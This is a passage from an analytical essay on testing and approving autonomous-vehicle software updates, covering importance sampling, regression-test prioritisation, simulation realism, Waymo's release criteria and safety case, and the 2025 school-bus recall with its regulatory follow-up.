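In one of the games, the predictor's final average precision, which measures how well it picks out failures, was 0.127 with no ordinary scenarios, 0.156 with 20% and 0.149 with 50%. As the share of ordinary scenarios rose, fewer of the scenarios predicted to fail actually failed. Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting in the predictor, just as it can in the car. Yang and colleagues try to limit this by fixing how often they retrain the predictor and how many passes it makes through the data.

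Mixing guarantees that every kind of failure will eventually appear, but this may take far too many trips. In the invented example, half the trips were already ordinary, and the engineers would still need 1.2 million trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one pedestrian crash.

The engineers can also run a new search for failures in the new version. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used a search algorithm to vary scenarios from real crashes in China while Baidu's Apollo driving system controlled the car. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than a genetic algorithm or random testing. Scenarios based on human crashes may miss failures specific to software, such as the one in the roundabout.

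A search can also adjust the traffic as the test proceeds. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and virtual vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the tested car copes well. Hazardous events, in which the car came within 2.5 seconds of a collision, rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. The increase shows that the test became harder, but without weights, the 5.80% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary roads.

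It is therefore best to search first and estimate afterwards. Once a search has found the pedestrian behind the van, the engineers can add that scenario to q. If 20,000 new trips are split equally between ordinary trips, trips with a sharp cut-in and trips with the pedestrian, the test will produce about 3,300 pedestrian crashes and 33 cut-in crashes. After weighting, the estimate will be close to the true 5.5 per million, provided the search found every important failure. Because it may have missed some, the engineers still need a separate upper limit on the crash rate for the ordinary trips.

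### Choosing which tests to repeat

A company also has a library of scenarios from earlier releases and may not have time to repeat them all after every update. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) presents CRISP, a method that uses results from before an update to decide which tests to run after it.

CRISP gives each earlier test a margin, the smallest distance by which the car met its requirement. The adaptive cruise control had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, so a test in which the smallest gap was 25 metres has a margin of 5 metres. CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first, on the assumption that the car is most likely to fail where it only just passed before.

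CRISP can save more time by skipping tests. The study simulated seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck. If their margins in a scenario differ by no more than a chosen threshold, CRISP tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies its result to the other six. On a replica of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by 0.94, so with a threshold of 5, CRISP needed to test only the pickup truck.

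The study covered cruise control and lane keeping in 22 driving scenarios. The original software passed all 224 tests, which took 59 hours to run. The researchers then made five updates, most of which clearly weakened the system. The table shows the results at the highest threshold, where CRISP runs one vehicle per scenario.

| Update | Tests that now fail | Failing tests missed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
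| Cruise control: 10% of braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 (15%) | 27% |
| Cruise control: shorter following distance, weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 1 (4%) | 27% |
| Lane keeping: 10% of steering range | 33 of 91 | 6 (18%) | 30% |
| Lane keeping: plans 7 steps ahead, not 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 (68%) | 30% |
| Lane keeping: underestimates bends | 7 of 91 | 0 | 30% |

A skipped failing test counts as found if the vehicle tested in its place also failed. Bombarda and colleagues say all tests take about equally long, so running one vehicle in seven should save about 86% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the savings they report. They report that a lower threshold found every failing cruise-control test and still saved time. For lane keeping, they found no threshold that reliably avoided missing failing tests.

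Reordering the tests is safer, since all of them still run. CRISP found failures earlier overall than random ordering or an established method that looks for abrupt jumps in the output. But the established method reached its first failure after an average of 1.6 tests, compared with 3.0 for CRISP and 5.3 for random ordering. If one failure is enough to stop a release, reaching the first one sooner may matter more.

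Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that CRISP works best when an update leaves the car weakest in the same situations as before. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this. In ContinualDrive's closed-loop tests, full fine-tuning of PlanTF produced a series of versions, and every scenario the deployed planner had passed was failed by at least one of them. After retraining a network, a company should therefore run the whole library, or at least add a random sample of the tests it would otherwise skip. If 3% of the skipped tests would fail, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

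### Simulating what the sensors see

The Michigan crash-rate tests supply the car with the true positions of other vehicles, so they give the same result before and after a perception update. A test can include perception without generating images by simulating perception errors. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes a test in which two cars start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h and a statistical model determines at each step whether the rear car detects the one ahead. The test uses importance sampling to make dangerous sequences of missed detections more common.

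A crude choice of q could make the simulated detector miss the car ahead half the time, whatever the distance. This would cause many crashes, but many of them would come from sequences of misses that the real detector would almost never produce, so those crashes would have tiny weights. The adaptive method uses ten rounds of 100 simulations to learn how the probability of a miss should depend on the distance between the cars.

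With this approach, an update changes p as well as q, because p describes the detector's errors. Suppose the old detector lost sight of a car for a full second once in 10,000 encounters and the new one does so once in 1,000. If the engineers keep the old p, they will underestimate the resulting crashes tenfold, however well they choose q. They need to refit the error model to the new detector's mistakes on labelled road recordings, which contain few examples of the rarest errors.

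A simulation that generates sensor data can test the perception network itself. Feng and colleagues developed software that draws virtual cars into real camera images, matches their lighting to the scene and can add rain, snow or fog. However, a detector might recognise a virtual car by an unnaturally sharp edge, or miss it because of an odd reflection. In either case, the test would be a misleading measure of how well the detector recognises real cars.

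A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would record next, given the car's actions. Liu and colleagues suggest adding sensor simulation with Nvidia's Omniverse and Cosmos, and regard world models as a promising way to make sensor data and human behaviour more realistic. They say more research is needed to close the gap between simulation and reality, particularly in reproducing human behaviour over long periods.

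Rare crashes are hard for world models to simulate because recordings contain few of them. The generated images may look convincing even though these are the situations where the model has the least evidence about what would happen. For instance, a pedestrian might disappear between frames, turning a crash into a safe pass. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each generated scene on a real road, which realistic images don't provide. If the world model and the driving network were trained on the same recordings, the kinds of object missing from the network's training may also be missing from the simulation.

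### Do simulated failures match real ones?

Liu and colleagues' track tests give some evidence that planning failures seen in simulation also occur in a real car. The Lincoln running Autoware crashed in a variety of ways on the Mcity track, and they describe these crashes as consistent with the simulated ones. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. They don't give a crash rate for the track, so the tests show only that similar kinds of crash occurred. The car again received the true positions of the virtual traffic, so the tests didn't check whether simulated sensor data is realistic.

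They also tested a Tesla Model 3 using its own sensors. Robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path, and the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. This is direct evidence about perception and planning together, but there was no matching simulation to compare it with. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The car ran software version 12.5.5, which is no longer current.

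Simulated tests of a changed perception model may not predict how well it handles real images. In the AR-TTA experiments described earlier, the adaptation method RMT beat the unchanged model on SHIFT's simulated images but did worse than it on CLAD-C's real ones. The datasets differ in more than realism, so the simulator may not be the cause. But a company choosing between these two models after testing only on SHIFT would have picked the worse one for the roads in CLAD-C.

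For a fairer check, engineers can recreate recorded scenes in the simulator and run the same perception model on each matched pair. They need to compare failures scene by scene, because overall failure rates can match even when the failures occur in different scenes. Suppose the old model misses a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 real scenes and in 20 of the simulated copies, and 16 of those scenes are the same. After retraining, it again misses 20 in each set, but only 4 are the same. The failure rate is still 2% in both sets, but most of the simulated failures are now in scenes where the model detects the real pedestrian. A q built from the simulated failures would therefore concentrate the next test on pedestrians the car can detect.

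Retraining a perception model can reduce the agreement between its results in simulation and on real scenes even if the simulator hasn't changed. The retrained network may rely on different features of the image, such as fine texture that the simulator reproduces badly. Engineers therefore need to repeat the matched comparison of real and simulated scenes after each perception update, using scenes that weren't used for training. If the agreement has fallen, they can still use simulation to test how the planner responds to the new model's measured errors, but they need real recordings and track tests with real sensors to learn which pedestrians the model misses.

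## Waymo's criteria for approving a new version

In May 2025, Waymo published an account of how it decides, after testing, whether to put a new version into service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria and the people who apply them. All the authors work for Waymo. The title comes from industry standards, which define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Some risk always remains, and reviewers have to judge whether it is reasonable.

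### A fixed version and three levels of approval

Each review covers one configuration of software, hardware and vehicle for one use, such as ride-hailing, and takes place at the end of a development cycle. A model that adapts while driving therefore wouldn't fit this process.

Every testing method has an owner, who recommends its targets and writes a report on each candidate version. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The owners, committee and board also set the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

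Waymo's descriptions differ on which updates need a review. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) required one for any new version, including a software upgrade. *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of the 2025 paper, refers to "safety-relevant software updates", so someone presumably decides first which updates are safety-relevant. A retrained driving network should always count as safety-relevant, because engineers can't tell from the new weights which situations it will handle differently.

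### What the twelve criteria catch

Three criteria address faults in the design. Engineers analyse hazards from component failures, software shortcomings and foreseeable misuse. They also look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and check that the system passes an explicit test for each requirement.

Six more criteria concern driving: collision avoidance in emergencies, predicted collision rates, traffic rules, high-severity scenarios, stops or slow driving that obstruct traffic, and behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

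The remaining three criteria deal with problems that turn up one at a time. Reviewers rate a software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if the incident that exposed it was minor. A risk-management programme tracks unresolved risks, and a field-safety programme monitors the fleet after release.

Suppose engineers retrain a perception network on recordings of pedestrians in heavy rain. The results below are invented, and so are the targets, because the 2025 paper gives none.

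| Measure | Target | Deployed version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance score, pedestrians in rain | at least 40 | 52 | 90 |
| Collision-avoidance score, cyclists at dusk | at least 40 | 78 | 45 |
| Serious collisions per million miles | below 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Serious collisions with cyclists per million miles | below 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Road workers' stop signs obeyed | at least 98% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

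The retrained version meets every target and has fewer serious collisions overall. But compared with the deployed version, it hits cyclists twice as often and ignores three times as many road workers' signs.

### Emergencies and predicted collisions

In the collision-avoidance tests, another road user creates a danger and the car must brake or steer at once. Waymo compares the car with a simulated human driver. One of these simulated drivers, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Each scenario counts for or against the car, depending on whether the car does better or worse than the simulated driver at avoiding the collision or limiting the injury. Each group of scenarios has its own passing score.

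In the example, each scenario adds or subtracts one point. The score for cyclists at dusk falls from 78 to 45 but still passes, because the benchmark is a human driver, not the deployed version. The total hides individual failures, as an average score does. The test can reveal a change in perception only if the network processes sensor data.

To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. Some of the data come from replaying old recordings with the new software, and some come from road tests with a human operator on board. If the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving. Replay works well for testing a perception network, which can process the original sensor data, but only while the simulated car stays close to the recorded path. Both methods also need a model of how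 other people would have reacted, and Waymo acknowledges that this adds uncertainty.

Reviewers compare the predicted rate with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. None of the other eleven criteria explicitly calls for a comparison with earlier releases. A supplementary "hillclimbing report" tracks selected measures from one release to the next, but only for information.

The comparison with human drivers is much easier than the comparison with the deployed version. Over 20 million simulated miles, the human benchmark in the example implies 40 serious collisions, while the retrained version would have about 9, which is a clear difference. In the same test, the deployed version would have about one serious collision with a cyclist and the retrained version two, a difference that could easily be chance. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take about 470 million miles with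 each version if the drives were independent. Replaying the same recordings through both versions would take fewer miles because the traffic would be the same. Even so, a car that is much safer than a human driver can get noticeably worse before either comparison shows it.

### Traffic rules and severe scenarios

Engineers test compliance with traffic rules by turning each rule into requirements they can check. The car needs a passing score in each group of scenarios, and for the most important rules it must also meet a target rate on the road or in simulation. Reviewers then examine a sample of the violations.

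Waymo allows either a rate per mile or a rate per encounter, and the rate per encounter is much more informative for rare situations. If a car meets a road worker's stop sign once every 10,000 miles and ignores 1.5% of these signs, it commits 1.5 violations per million miles, which looks negligible beside common faults such as stopping in the wrong place. But the car fails in about one of every 67 encounters, which would be alarming for road workers.

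The high-severity assessment covers scenarios that could cause serious injury. Reviewers check whether the tests include the foreseeable scenarios, how well the car performs in them, and how often new ones still turn up. A falling discovery rate suggests that few remain unknown. But that rate may be out of date after retraining, because the new network can fail in scenarios that were harmless for the old one.

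In the example, the review of vulnerable road users is the criterion most likely to lead to the correct decision. It collects notable events involving pedestrians and cyclists from all the other criteria, so a reviewer would see the lower avoidance score and the predicted cyclist collisions together. Because the assessment is partly qualitative, the reviewer could take both results into account even though neither misses its target.

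### Reusing data from earlier versions

Reviewers can combine tests of the candidate with driving data from earlier approved versions that remain "behaviorally relevant". How much they rely on the older data depends partly on how much the software has changed. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data give different degrees of confidence, but they give no rule for deciding what is still relevant. They also don't give a probability that an update does no harm, which the Bayesian methods require.

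After engineers retrain a perception network, it would make sense to separate old data about the road from old data about the car. Records of how often cyclists appear at dusk remain useful after the update, but the old network's detection rate doesn't show how well the new one will detect them. Engineers could measure that by running the new network on the same recordings.

### Approval with limits

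The Safety Board also decides how the new version will enter service. It can exclude difficult conditions, such as dense fog, from the ODD. It can release the version to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage between cities.

Without these limits, the fleet in the example, which drives 450,000 miles a day, would have one extra serious collision with a cyclist about every six weeks. With a cap of 1 million miles, the expected number of extra collisions is 0.05. The cap also limits what the company can learn, because there is a 90% chance that the retrained version would drive that distance without a serious collision with a cyclist.

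The benefits and risks of a release also depend on the city. By early 2026, Waymo served the public in ten US cities, including Miami and Phoenix, according to Liu and colleagues. The retrained network would benefit pedestrians in rainy Miami, but in Phoenix, cyclists would bear the added risk and pedestrians would gain little. The Board could start in Miami, or it could keep the old version everywhere until engineers have retrained the network again with more recordings of cyclists at dusk. Waiting is better if the delay is short, because the regression is already known and the extra recordings could plausibly fix it.

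After release, field-safety staff check whether the car performs as the review predicted. As of 2020, engineers were on call at all hours and could take all or part of the fleet off the road. If cars pass too close to cyclists at dusk, for example, staff should receive reports before anyone is hurt, provided that riders, cyclists or the company's own software detect the problem.

Some failures appear only across a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo told California's regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge. The criterion for obstructing traffic uses rates of stopping and delay, and an average rate doesn't show whether the stops are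 spread over a month or happen in the same hour.

### Which parts of a safety case survive an update

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. After an update, engineers have to work out which claims still hold. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, present a formal method for doing this. It gives each part of the case one of three labels:

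- **Reuse:** the claim or evidence still holds.
- **Recheck:** nobody can yet tell.
- **Revise:** it no longer holds.

The method first works down from the main claim, updating claims about components that have changed and checking whether each argument still covers everything it should. It then works back up from the evidence, giving each claim the worst label among the claims and argument that support it. From best to worst, the labels are "reuse", "recheck" and "revise". If people wrote an argument by hand without a formal template, the method marks everything beneath it "recheck".

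Murphy and colleagues tried this on a family of medical infusion pumps, which had to stop giving a drug as soon as an alarm sounded. They changed the pumps' optional display and added a programmable infusion rate with its own alarm. All the evidence for pumps without a display remained valid, while existing pumps with a display needed a recheck. Pumps with the programmable rate needed a revised argument because the old one didn't cover the new alarm.

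For the retrained perception network, engineers could reuse evidence about the brakes but would have to recheck test results for the old network. If the new network also recognised a new class of object, they would have to revise any argument that covers the classes one by one. The main claim depends on perception, so the method could not mark it "reuse" until engineers had fresh evidence. The method can therefore show them where to look, but not whether the network is safe. For some simple models, software can compare the old and new versions and show that an earlier result still holds. Murphy and colleagues had no such tool for the pump tests, so existing pumps with a display needed a recheck. Comparing versions in this way is much harder for a retrained network with millions of changed weights.

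The labels can also be wrong if the case doesn't record what a claim depends on. Murphy and colleagues assume that claims which don't refer to the changed system remain true. However, the claim "the simulator is realistic enough" can become false after retraining, because retraining can change how well simulated results match real ones. The claim should therefore refer to both the simulator and this particular network. Murphy and colleagues describe their own case as narrow and call for trials with engineers in industry.

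Other proposals add ways to keep the safety case current. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) recommends automatic rechecks for claims that are easy to test and manual review for high-stakes ones. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), data from the road can trigger a revision of the case at any time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for direct comparisons between versions, regression tests and a log of release approvals.

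Waymo's safety case is an argument that the company's methods, if staff apply them consistently, will produce safe releases now and in future. It can stay almost unchanged through most updates because it is mainly about the process. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about any particular release, so that evidence has to come from the readiness review.

### Should a failed test block a release?

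Waymo combines the twelve criteria by judgment. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion dominates the others or formally takes priority in blocking a release. A single event can still block a release, and they report that this has happened.

Waymo has good reasons to use judgment. No single measure is enough, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure may have an excellent collision record while blocking an ambulance. Requiring an update to pass every test also works badly when there are many tests. If a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each of 100 independent tests, only 0.6% of harmless updates would pass them all. Engineers could make each test more lenient, but then each would miss more real regressions. Waymo's process also leaves a record, since method owners write reports comparing results with targets set before the review. Separate safety specialists write the safety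 case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, describes safety as meeting several constraints at once instead of minimising total risk (*What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, 2025). Koopman and Widen apply this to driving, arguing that a vehicle must be safer than human drivers overall, but must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently. On their view, the retrained network should fail because it protects pedestrians partly at the expense of cyclists.

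Waymo agrees with Koopman and Widen that average risk isn't enough, and its criteria cover many of the same issues. They disagree over whether a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. Waymo's published process doesn't rule this out. Koopman and Widen's objection is more convincing for serious regressions in identifiable situations, since the people who bear the extra risk are often not the people who benefit. For small differences that could be due to chance, judgment is hard to avoid. One compromise would be to stop a release whenever it misses a target, unless the Safety Board gives a written reason for going ahead.

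A more basic problem is that the paper leaves out thresholds. The high-severity criterion, for example, has "X%" in place of the figure for choosing priority scenarios. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. They also cite other publications on how Waymo sets some of its targets. Waymo could publish the rest without waiting for an industry standard, though it may have to keep some scenario details private so that companies can't train their cars to pass particular tests.

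### Who checks the decision

The Safety Board is internal. In 2020, its members were executives from Waymo's safety, engineering and product teams, who know the system well but also have reasons to want a release. Koopman told the US Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Koopman (2024) objects that no rule requires independent technical oversight, and asks companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo sets targets in advance, but outsiders can't see whether a release met them.

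The same difficulty applies to taking a version out of service. A Texas school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman later asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria should make a company stop operating. Waymo's field-safety criterion allows for a full or partial suspension, but the 2025 paper gives no threshold for one.

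In *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*, Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, examined how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and checked that they followed the policies. They found that the safety case programme met an international standard and an industry guideline. This is useful evidence that Waymo has a process and follows it. But Waymo's account doesn't mention any independent test of a software release, so the audit provides little evidence about whether a particular update was safe.

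According to Waymo, California's Department of Motor Vehicles also approved an expansion of Waymo's ODD in November 2025 to cover new territory and a new vehicle. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) gives regulators and the public questions to ask, on the grounds that most people can't fully vet the industry's claims. They can use the checklist to find missing answers, but they still need the data to check numerical claims.

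Other developers also rely on judgment. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in Europe and Asia. None reported a generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough. The experts described a mixture of requirements, performance measures, test coverage and engineering experience. One company released software in stages with a mileage target for each, but an expert at another said it was hard to know how much road testing was enough. Two said that time and resources affected how much testing they did.

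Song and colleagues sampled only nine experts, seven of whom came through the researchers' own contacts, but their study gives little reason to think that Waymo is hiding an answer its competitors have found. Waymo could still let outsiders check its judgment by publishing, for each major release, the targets, the results, the changes from the previous version and any target that the Safety Board waived.

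## The Waymo school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, a software release that Waymo had approved caused some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, but its cars kept passing them. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a review of whether the fix was adequate.

### An old feature and new predictions

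Waymo described the fault in a report to the regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle. It then moved off, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. (The stop arm is a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus.)

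The feature predated the release, and Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour before. Testing only the new predictions could have missed the problem, because predictions can become more accurate on average and still cause an unchanged part of the software to make a worse decision.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo wrote and validated a fix, then released it outside the normal schedule, installing it in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on a recall after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

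This explains only some of the incidents. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). An August release can't have caused a violation in May, so there was probably at least one other cause.

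### How the failures came to light

NHTSA opened its first inquiry on 17 October 2025 because of a media report. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes the incident, in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet covering two million miles a week had very likely done something similar before.

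Most of the later evidence came from Austin, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras are meant to catch any driver who passes a stopped bus. Software picks out likely violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings of Waymo cars.

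None of these incidents involved a collision, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. Waymo's own monitoring did find it, apparently early, but the cameras let outsiders count incidents independently of Waymo and keep counting after the company had announced a fix. That count covers only places with cameras, so Austin may be prominent in this case as much because it has 519 camera-equipped buses as because of how Waymo's cars drive there.

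### What a fix has to handle

With the hotfix, the software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo says the release included other improvements around school buses but doesn't describe them.

Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all. A car that doesn't stop may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and preventing stopped cars from moving off too early wouldn't fix that.

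School buses differ in their lights and stop arms, and a car can meet one from behind, from ahead or from a side street. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, but they differ on details such as whether traffic on the far side of a divided road must stop too. Stopping too much is also an error, because a car that would not move anywhere near a bus could block the bus or an ambulance, which the original feature was meant to prevent.

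In early December, after the fix was in service, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Seven buses, four directions of approach and three stages of the stop (signals starting, on and ending) make 84 combinations. If the two cars split these between them, they had less than six minutes for each, without repeating any in different light or weather. Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers thought recognizing the signals might be part of the problem. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

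### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout began only on 5 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

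The school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, and more followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Meanwhile, KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that Waymo's fix had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers".

The district put the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. The five new violations occurred over about five school weeks, allowing for holidays, and the old rate would have produced 7.5 in that time. If the fix had done nothing, there would still have been a 24% chance of five or fewer violations. If it had halved the rate, there would have been a 32% chance of five or more. Austin's count in mid-January therefore showed that the fix hadn't ended the violations, but not whether it had prevented half of them or none.

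Testing the driving software alone would not have found the cause of the violation on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them, opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction to a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

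The software had stopped for the bus and sent remote staff a sensible question, so this would have counted as a success in a simulation that assumed correct answers. To validate such an update, engineers also need to measure how often remote staff answer wrongly and decide whether one wrong answer should be enough to send the car past a bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which somewhat supports Waymo's point that human drivers often do this.

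### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports," as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

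Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential. This makes it hard to interpret the statement that "a majority" came after the fix. Austin had about 13 school weeks before the fix on 17 November 2025, and about 35 more before the query opened. Even if the fix had halved the weekly number of violations, 57% of them would have come after it. But if there were hardly any after March, as Waymo's statement implies, the periods before and after the fix were about equally long, and a majority after the fix means that the weekly number didn't fall. Publishing the date of each incident would show whether it did.

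Waymo's statement is also useful evidence, if it is complete. There have been about 20 school weeks since the end of March. If Waymo were still committing even one violation a week in Austin, a run that long without any would be practically impossible by chance, provided that the cameras were still working and Waymo still drove there at school hours. The run would be good evidence that something improved in the spring of 2026, but not that the November fix worked. The statement is also limited to citations, and a car is unlikely to get one for passing a bus that has no camera.

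### Violations per encounter

These counts don't show how likely a Waymo car is to pass a stopped bus when it meets one. That requires dividing the number of violations by the number of encounters. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). In public, Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), which may include encounters with moving buses.

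The number of encounters with stopped school buses has probably grown with the fleet. The 2,895 vehicles in the query are nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That implies a fleet of about 3,900, up from the 3,067 vehicles in the recall. If each car meets as many stopped buses as before, an unchanged number of violations would mean the rate per encounter had fallen by about a fifth.

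Checking Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers also requires knowing how often drivers encounter stopped school buses. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers by the time Waymo had 24. If both totals cover the same period, Waymo accounts for about one violation in 290. Its cars are then better than the average driver only if they account for more than one in 290 encounters with stopped buses.

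Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, made a different comparison, noting that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. This is unfair to Waymo, because one driver meets far fewer buses in a few months than a fleet does. But Pickford has a point about correction, because a driver who gets a ticket can be more careful the next day, while every car in a fleet runs the same software and can repeat a mistake until engineers find the cause and release an update that works.

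A good overall rate could hide a serious weakness. Most encounters may be easy, because the car comes up behind a bus on a narrow street and can only wait. If one encounter in 200 is an approach from a side street and the car fails half of those, they add only 0.25 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Engineers therefore need to count encounters by direction, signal and type of bus, and compare the failure rates of the old software, the new software and human drivers.

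### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo hasn't said publicly whether the hotfix retrained a learned model, changed hand-written rules or did both. It says one goal no longer takes priority over another, which would fit a changed rule, but training could have the same effect. It also isn't public whether the August change to the predictions involved retraining, or why the violations continued after November.

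Waymo attributes the fault to the way new predictions affected an existing feature, so the case is not evidence of catastrophic forgetting. By Waymo's own account, though, the August release caused a regression. The November fix passed validation, but further violations followed. They could have come from remote assistants' mistakes, unfamiliar signals, whatever caused the May incident in Atlanta, or the fix itself. Each possibility calls for a different test, so a company that knows only that violations continue doesn't yet know what to validate next.

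### Going back, or driving less

The recall report describes a new release and doesn't mention returning to the software Waymo used before August. Going back would have removed the fault quickly, but it would also have undone the other changes made in August, and the incident in May suggests that the older software sometimes passed buses too.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

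Waymo was more cautious about freeway construction zones and suspended freeway rides in May 2026 partly because of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted in July, states that cars could enter these zones at speed because they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Freeway rides later resumed. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, states that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November and that California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market and continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

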